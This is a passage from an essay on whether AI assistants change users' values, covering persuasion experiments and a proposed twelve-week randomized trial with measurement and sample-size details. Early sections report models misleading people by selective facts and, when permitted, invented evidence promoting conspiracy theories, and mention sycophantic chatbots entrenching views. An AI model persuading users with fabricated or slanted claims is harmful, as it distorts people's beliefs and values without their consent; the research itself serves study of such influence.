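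In the third of four experiments, with 818 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief in the theory then rose by only 4.55 points when GPT-4o argued for it, but still fell by 11 points when it argued against it. The instruction therefore weakened GPT-4o's case for the theory much more than its case against it.

The instruction reduced the model's effect in two ways. The model did not promote the theory in 14.8 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it presented the facts. When it did promote the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, or 64 percent of the standard model's. Weaker arguments therefore explain a little over 4 points of the 7.4-point drop, and failures to argue as instructed explain about 3. This split is approximate because the model may have failed to promote mainly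 those theories that were already hard to defend.

The remaining 7.6 points matter most for values. Only 5.9 percent of the checkable claims that the accuracy-bound model made in favour of conspiracies were clearly false, compared with 22.8 percent for the standard model. The accuracy-bound model could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. A reply to the woman could also mislead her without saying anything false if it mentioned the salary, the promotion she missed and her brother's shorter drive, but not her father's knee. The chatbots that framed the same defence figures in different ways showed that accurate facts can move attitudes in either direction. An accuracy rule would protect her beliefs about her father's health better than it would protect the weight she gives to caring for him.

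Training seems to affect how accurate a model stays when it is told to mislead people. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points when told to promote them. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

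Corrections also worked. When a second chatbot conversation rebutted the false claims from the first experiment, participants ended up believing the theory 5.8 points less than at the start. But telling people that writing suggestions had been biased did not undo the suggestions' effect. One likely reason is that the corrections answered specific claims, while the notice about bias did not address the writers' reasons for their views. An assistant that had exaggerated the job's prospects could correct itself in the same way, but one that had only dwelt on ambition for six months would have no false claim to correct.

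### Whether an assistant can avoid adding values

One view is that an assistant should help people work out what they value without contributing values of its own. OpenAI comes close to this view when it writes that an assistant's purpose is "to assist humanity, not to shape it". It argues that forming opinions is central to people's autonomy and identity. Meyer and colleagues make a similar case for having chatbots ask questions, which lets people re-examine a belief without the chatbot asserting anything.

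Critics of this view reply that neutrality is impossible, and they can draw arguments from both sources. OpenAI tells its assistant not to avoid controversial subjects, on the grounds that refusing to discuss one implicitly supports the status quo. Meyer and colleagues warn that someone could use reflective questions to weaken true beliefs. Kanwal and Tran go further, saying that people often construct a preference while answering a question about it.

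To be neutral, an assistant must also decide which questions are open. OpenAI treats a liking for anchovy ice cream as a personal preference, euthanasia as a contested moral question and slavery as a settled one. An assistant has to put the woman's message into one of these categories before it can reply. If it replies "Only you can decide what's right for you", it treats her move as an individual choice. Many families would think that her parents and brother should have a say, or that a daughter's duty settles the question. In Schwartz's terms, the reply favours self-direction over tradition and conformity. Such wording might help explain why supposedly neutral chatbots moved people toward personal priorities in Rahman and colleagues' trial, but the researchers did not test that.

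These objections show that an assistant cannot be perfectly neutral, but some replies influence people much more than others. A developer can check for one important kind of bias by reversing the user's leaning. The developer can change the woman's message to say that she thinks she wants to stay, then see whether the assistant questions her as closely and gives her as many reasons to reconsider. An assistant that passes this test may still favour individual choice, but it does not push users further in the direction they already lean.

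An assistant that reflects both women's words back equally faithfully would pass the reversal test, but some argue that this reflection is enough to entrench a view. Experiments on shared reality make this plausible, but the trials described here do not settle it, because Song and colleagues' agreeing chatbot also supplied arguments and Meyer and colleagues' chatbot asked for reservations. To isolate the effect of reflection, researchers would have to compare an assistant that only restates what users write with one that merely acknowledges each message.

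### What questions cost people who want an answer

Questions take time, and many users just want an answer. OpenAI tells its assistant to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of asking. The assistant should usually attempt an answer and mention what further information would help. For example, if someone asks about colleges in Rochester, it should assume that she means the city in New York and say so. Similarly, Anthropic points out that a person who asks for code may not want to learn programming. The tired user who wanted someone to decide when he should eat lunch would not benefit from discussing his values.

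A wrong assumption about the woman's priorities would harm her more and be harder for her to notice. Users ask for advice about their own lives in only a small share of conversations, so one extra question each time is a small burden, provided the assistant answers everything else directly.

Asking questions has greater drawbacks once the questions no longer help. By September the woman has explained her dilemma a dozen times, and the employer may want an answer by Friday. Another "What matters most to you?" could feel like evasion, and she might turn to an assistant that tells her to go. She may have good reasons for wanting a verdict, such as exhaustion or a wish to test her reaction to it.

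An assistant can be direct without ranking the user's values for her. It could write, "If you would regret missing your parents' last healthy years more than missing this promotion, turn it down. If you would resent them for it, go." This tells her how the decision depends on her priorities. The answer is not perfectly neutral, because it leaves out other options, such as asking her brother to do more or asking her employer to let her work from home two days a week.

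She may read that and ask what the assistant would do in her place. If the assistant refused to answer, it would be treating her as unable to hear an opinion without adopting it. If it gives one opinion and the strongest reason against it, she has something to argue with. If she asks for a new opinion every week, the assistant would do better to point that out and suggest that she talk to her parents.

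## How to measure value change caused by assistants

No published trial appears to have measured people's value priorities before and after weeks of ordinary conversation with an assistant. Rahman and colleagues measured priorities, but only within one session. The eight-week UBI trial and the three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots ran longer, but they measured attitudes, habits and feelings instead. Researchers could fill this gap by randomly assigning people to different kinds of assistant, or to none, for twelve weeks and measuring their values at the start, at the end and three months later.

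### Choosing what to measure

The obvious instrument is Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Each item describes a person, for example "It is important to her never to annoy anyone", which expresses conformity. Respondents rate how much she resembles them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), and their score for a value is the average of its items. According to *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021), people can recognise their own values in such portraits even if they have never put them into abstract terms. In his older Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate terms such as "equality" and "wealth" directly. The table compares his four questionnaires. Reliability in the table means how well the items for one value agree with each other, with 1 as the maximum.

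| Questionnaire | Items | Minutes most people need | Average reliability of the ten values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 57 | 10–20 | 0.61 |
| PVQ21 | 21 | 2–5 | 0.57 |
| PVQ40 | 40 | 4–8 | 0.64 |
| PVQ-RR (revised version) | 57 | 4–8 | 0.77 |

The revised version is best for the main surveys because it is the most reliable and still takes only a few minutes. For quick checks between surveys, *Two Short Measures of Values (TIVI and TwIVI)* offers 10- and 20-item versions.

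Some people rate nearly everything 5 or 6, while others rarely go above 4. Researchers therefore usually centre the scores, which means subtracting a person's average rating across all items from her score for each value. Suppose the woman with the job offer scores 5.0 on benevolence and 4.0 on achievement in March, and averages 4.2 across all items. Her centred scores are 0.8 and −0.2. In September she scores 5.2 and 4.6 and averages 4.7, so her centred scores are 0.5 and −0.1. Her raw benevolence score has risen, but benevolence is now less important to her relative to her other values, and relative importance is what matters in Schwartz's theory.

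Centring also discards information. Borg and Bardi (2016) argue in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* that people with a high average may be more guided by values in general. If an assistant made its users care more about everything, centred scores would not show it. Centring can also lower the scores of values that have not changed. If one of ten equally weighted values rises by a point, the centred scores of the other nine each drop by 0.1. Researchers should therefore report raw scores too, and check whether the value opposed to the one that rose falls further than the rest.

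People can rate everything as important on a questionnaire, so the trial should also make them choose between things they value. Participants could choose between invented jobs that differ in salary and in distance from family. If someone at first would move four hours away for an extra $20,000, and later would do it for $12,000, she has changed how she weighs pay against distance from family. That change may apply only to jobs, so the trial should also include choices she never discussed with the assistant, such as whether a town should fund business grants or home care. Each question should state the relevant facts, so that participants don't change their answers just because their beliefs about home care have changed.

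Researchers can also check behaviour. Participants could divide a $20 bonus between themselves and a charity, and answer phone prompts at random moments about how they are spending their time. Actions are a noisy guide to values, since a tax bill might lead the lawyer to give less this month. But if achievement scores rose while donations, time use and trade-offs all stayed the same, people might have changed only how they describe themselves.

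### How much values change without an assistant

Researchers measure stability by correlating people's earlier and later scores. A correlation of 1 means that everyone keeps the same place relative to the others. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave the PVQ to 270 people aged 20 to 28 three times at four-year intervals. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* followed 1,599 Dutch people using a different questionnaire, and Smallenbroek and colleagues cite figures from an Australian study.

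| Study | Interval | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues | Four years | 0.69, then 0.77 over the next four |
| Australian study | Two years | 0.26 to 0.58, depending on the value |
| Dutch panel | One to three years | 0.53 |
| Dutch panel | Twelve years | 0.44 |

Much of the shortfall from 1 is measurement error, not change. *Development and Validation of the Values Internalization Scale* reports correlations of only 0.60 to 0.69 for its own scale after five weeks, when few people's values can have changed much. It also cites an average of 0.64 for repeated measurements of Schwartz's ten values. The Dutch figures point the same way. If error is equally large in every survey, it cancels out when one correlation is divided by the other:

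$$\frac{0.44}{0.53} \approx 0.83$$

After allowing for error, the correlation over twelve years is still about 83 percent as high as the correlation over one to three years.

These correlations cannot detect a shift that everyone shares. If an assistant raised every user's achievement score by half a point, their rank order would stay the same and the correlation would be 1. Published figures cannot replace a comparison group either. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* notes that most studies following adults cover three months to three years and use convenience samples. None of these studies can show how this trial's participants would otherwise have changed over these twelve weeks.

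### Why some participants need to go without

A trial cannot isolate the effect of using an assistant if every participant uses one. A trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had this limitation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. All nine resulting groups used a chatbot, and the "control" condition was ordinary ChatGPT in text form.

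Over the four weeks, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The study compared voice with text but had no group without ChatGPT, so the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT had caused either change. Holidays or the season might have done so. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier, but they had chosen how long to use it, and whatever led them to use it more may also have made them lonely.

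A values trial could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it ends in late December, and benevolence rises by 0.15 SD among people with an affirming assistant, 0.10 SD among people with a questioning one, and 0.12 SD among people without an assistant. The affirming assistant then added 0.03 SD, and the questioning one reduced the rise by 0.02 SD. Without the third group, both assistants would seem to make people kinder.

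Researchers should first survey participants' values before the participants receive an assistant or learn which kind they will have. Fang and colleagues first measured emotional dependence on the chatbot after a week of use, so they could not see any change during that week.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* did include people without a chatbot. Its 183 participants spent at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion chatbot Replika or playing word games. The chatbot had no detectable overall effect on social health. Word games take up the same time, but they don't ask players to put anything about their lives into words. Four groups would do more to separate the possible causes of a change in values:

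- People with an affirming assistant, which takes their side
- People with a questioning assistant, which asks about their priorities and gives no verdict
- People who write about their decisions in a private diary
- People who do none of these things

Comparing the two assistants would show the effect of affirmation. Comparing the questioning assistant with the diary would show what a responsive listener adds to writing, and comparing the diary with no activity would show the effect of articulation alone.

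The diary writers and the last group would have to stay away from assistants for twelve weeks, and many wouldn't. If 90 percent of people in the assistant groups use one, but so do 40 percent of the others, usage differs by only 50 percentage points, and the intention-to-treat effect is half of what it would be if everyone complied. Detecting it would then take four times as many people. Researchers could recruit people who have never used an assistant, who may be unusual, or pay regular users to stop, which would test whether an existing change reverses rather than whether a new one occurs. The UBI trial found that particular subjects rarely come up in ordinary use, so researchers should also record how often each participant discusses a real conflict between values.

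### How many people the trial needs

Two groups never have exactly the same average, even when the treatment does nothing. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, researchers need the effect to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference. With *n* people in each group, the standard error in SD units is

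$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r^2)}{n}}$$

Here *r* is the correlation between first and last scores. Where people started predicts part of where they finish, and adjusting for it removes that part of the variation. Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2(1-r^2)}{d^2}$$

| Effect to detect | People per group if *r* = 0.8 | People per group if *r* = 0.64 |
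|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 142 | 232 |
| 0.1 SD | 565 | 926 |
| 0.034 SD (the covert assistant's effect on views of UBI) | about 4,900 | about 8,000 |

Judging by the stability figures, a correlation of 0.8 is optimistic for a single value but more plausible for a broad dimension such as self-enhancement against self-transcendence, which averages many items. Researchers could also survey everyone twice before the trial and average the answers. If any two surveys correlate at 0.64, the average of the first two would correlate with the final survey at about 0.71, and detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would take 785 people per group instead of 926.

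If *r* is 0.8, the values trial needs 2,260 people to finish, with 565 in each of four groups. The OpenAI and MIT trial enrolled 2,539 people and included 981 of them, or 39 percent, in its final analysis. At that rate, the values trial would have to enrol about 5,850 people. The UBI trial kept 81 percent of its participants through the final survey, and with that retention the values trial would have to enrol only about 2,800.

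Enrolling more people can replace participants who drop out or are excluded, but it does not remove the bias their loss can cause. Fang and colleagues excluded people who missed three days in a row, sent few messages, answered surveys late or used the wrong mode. Such exclusions can undo random assignment if they remove different kinds of people from each group. Suppose ambitious users enjoy an affirming assistant and stay, but find a questioning one tiresome and leave. The people who remain with the questioning assistant will look less ambitious even if nobody has changed. Adjusting for participants' initial scores can correct for this, but not for the loss of people who quit because they dislike how they are changing. Researchers should keep surveying everyone they assigned, including those who stop using the assistant, and pay them for completing surveys rather than for chatting.

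### Changes that an average hides

Individual changes can cancel out in a group's average, as in the example of users with opposite leanings. The table compares three patterns that would leave the average unchanged. It assumes that scores follow a bell curve with a starting spread of 1 SD and that first and last scores have a correlation of 0.8.

| What the assistant does | Average change | Spread of final scores | Typical size of a person's change |
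|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.00 SD | 0.50 SD |
| Moves half up and half down by 0.3 SD, whichever way they lean | 0 | 1.04 SD | 0.56 SD |
| Moves everyone 0.3 SD further the way they already lean | 0 | 1.21 SD | 0.50 SD |
| Moves everyone 20 percent closer to a model whose values match the group average | 0 | 0.80 SD | 0.48 SD |

A test of spread compares the final standard deviations of two groups. It would detect the entrenchment in the third row with about 210 people per group, but would need over 4,000 to detect the scattered shifts in the second row. Those shifts are easier to detect by measuring how far each person has moved from her starting point, ignoring direction, which would take about 800 people per group.

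That measure has two weaknesses. Scores move by 0.50 SD even when the assistant has no effect, because of measurement error and ordinary change, so the figure is hard to interpret without a comparison group that has no assistant. The measure also misses entrenchment, because regression to the mean pulls extreme scores inward while the assistant pushes them outward, and the two effects nearly cancel. A better test for entrenchment is to plot each person's last score against their first. If affirmation entrenches people, the line should be steeper in the affirming group than in the group without an assistant.

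Researchers can also compare a person's whole ranking of values with her earlier one. In the Dutch panel, the median correlation between a person's rankings twelve years apart was 0.70. If rankings changed more over twelve weeks in the group with an assistant than in the group without one, that would be evidence of drift, even if different people had moved in different directions. This comparison wouldn't show which values had changed.

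A narrower spread in users' values could mean that users are converging on the model's values, or only that they are becoming more like one another. Researchers could distinguish these by randomly assigning people to two models that express different priorities. They would score each model's replies to users as well as its questionnaire answers, because its advice may favour different values from its questionnaire answers. If users are adopting their model's values, each group should move closer to its own model's measured values than the other group does. If both groups moved equally toward both models' values, a shared norm or the time of year would be a more likely cause.

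### When answers change but values do not

Twelve weeks of conversation might change what the questions mean to people. After many talks about "healthy boundaries", the woman might count a weekly phone call as devoted care for her parents. She would then give herself the same benevolence score as before while doing less for them. To detect this, researchers could describe the same fictional daughter in every survey and ask how caring she is. If participants rate her as more caring over time, their standard has changed. Asking people at the end what they used to value might not solve the problem, because they may misremember.

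Participants may also give the answers they think the researchers want. Researchers could reduce this by placing the values questions in a longer survey on health and work, and by having a separate organisation run the donation task. A friend or partner who does not know which group the participant is in could also rate the participant's values. *Rank-Order Consistency and Profile Stability of Self- and Informant-Reports of Personal Values* found that other people's ratings were as stable over three years as self-ratings. Still, a friend hears much of what the participant says about herself, so the two ratings are not fully independent.

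### Inferring values from chat logs

Questionnaires interrupt people, and participants know what they are being asked. An AI that could infer values from existing chat logs might track thousands of users from week to week. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether an AI could make such inferences for 20 people in their twenties who had chatted for about a month with Day, the humanlike chatbot described earlier. Each participant completed the 57-item PVQ-RR. An AI then answered the same items on the participant's behalf, using only the chats.

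The AI gave the same answer as the participant 30.1 percent of the time and came within one point 63.6 percent of the time. By comparison, two people picking at random from a six-point scale would land within a point of each other 44 percent of the time, and more often if both favoured the upper end. For independent thinking, the AI was within a point on 74.6 percent of answers, but agreement corrected for chance was 0.01, where 0 means no better than guessing. Across all values, the AI's scores and the participants' own had a correlation of about 0.58. Part of that could come from knowing what most people value, since a model that had read nothing could guess that someone ranks kindness above power.

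One participant rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the AI gave it 2 because he had never mentioned it. The AI also inferred that another participant cared little about wealth, partly because he had eaten a cheap kebab. Such errors would be especially damaging in a study of change. If a user changes jobs in June and then talks only about her new job, a system that treats silence as indifference will report that her family has become less important to her. A newer model might draw better inferences, but it would still have no evidence on subjects that users don't bring up.

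Logs also don't allow a fair comparison between groups. An affirming assistant may draw out more talk about the user's own needs, so transcripts would differ even if values did not. The diary writers would produce a different kind of text, and people who neither used an assistant nor kept a diary would produce none. Researchers could avoid this by having everyone write about the same two dilemmas, without AI, at the start and end of the trial. A model could then rate the essays without being given the writer's group or the date. The logs would still be useful for checking what each assistant had said.

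Collecting logs creates risks for participants and for the people they mention. Seventeen of the 20 participants in Yun and colleagues' study worried about companies using such technology to profile people's values. Chats about a mother or a roommate also reveal things about someone who never agreed to take part. The researchers used pseudonyms and encrypted drives, and deleted the chat logs and interview recordings after 30 days. In the four-week trial, OpenAI staff removed identifying details before MIT received the conversations. A values trial could go further by scoring the conversations on a secure system and releasing only the scores. Participants should also be able to stay in the trial without sharing their logs, because otherwise the trial would lose the people with the most private problems.

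### Asking people whether they stand by the change

At the end of a study, researchers could show participants how their values had changed and ask whether they endorsed the change. This is risky because much of the apparent change in any one person is noise. If the two measurements have a correlation of 0.8, one person in twenty would move by more than 1.24 SD without using an assistant. Telling the woman that she now cares less about her family, when she may only have answered carelessly in March, could itself change how she sees herself. The participant who had rated national security 5 began to doubt his answer after reading the AI's explanation, and agreed that he just didn't think about it.

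A blind choice would be safer. Yun and colleagues showed 20 people two unlabelled charts, one based on their own questionnaire and one on the AI's answers, and asked which represented them better. Fifteen chose their own. A values trial could similarly show each person her first and last profiles, unlabelled, and ask which one she would rather live by. After she chose, the researchers would tell her which was which, explain how her assistant had been instructed to respond, and ask again.

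The group without an assistant should also choose between their earlier and later profiles, because people may simply prefer their most recent answers. If 70 percent of that group chose the later profile but only 50 percent of the affirming group did, the affirming assistant would probably have moved some people in a direction they did not want. If the two groups chose alike at first, but fewer people in the affirming group chose the later profile after learning that their assistant would have agreed with anything, they would be objecting to how their values had changed rather than to the values themselves. This exercise should come after all the other measurements, including those taken three months after participants give up the assistant, so that it cannot affect the other results. The assistant's influence on participants will also be less recent when they judge its effects.
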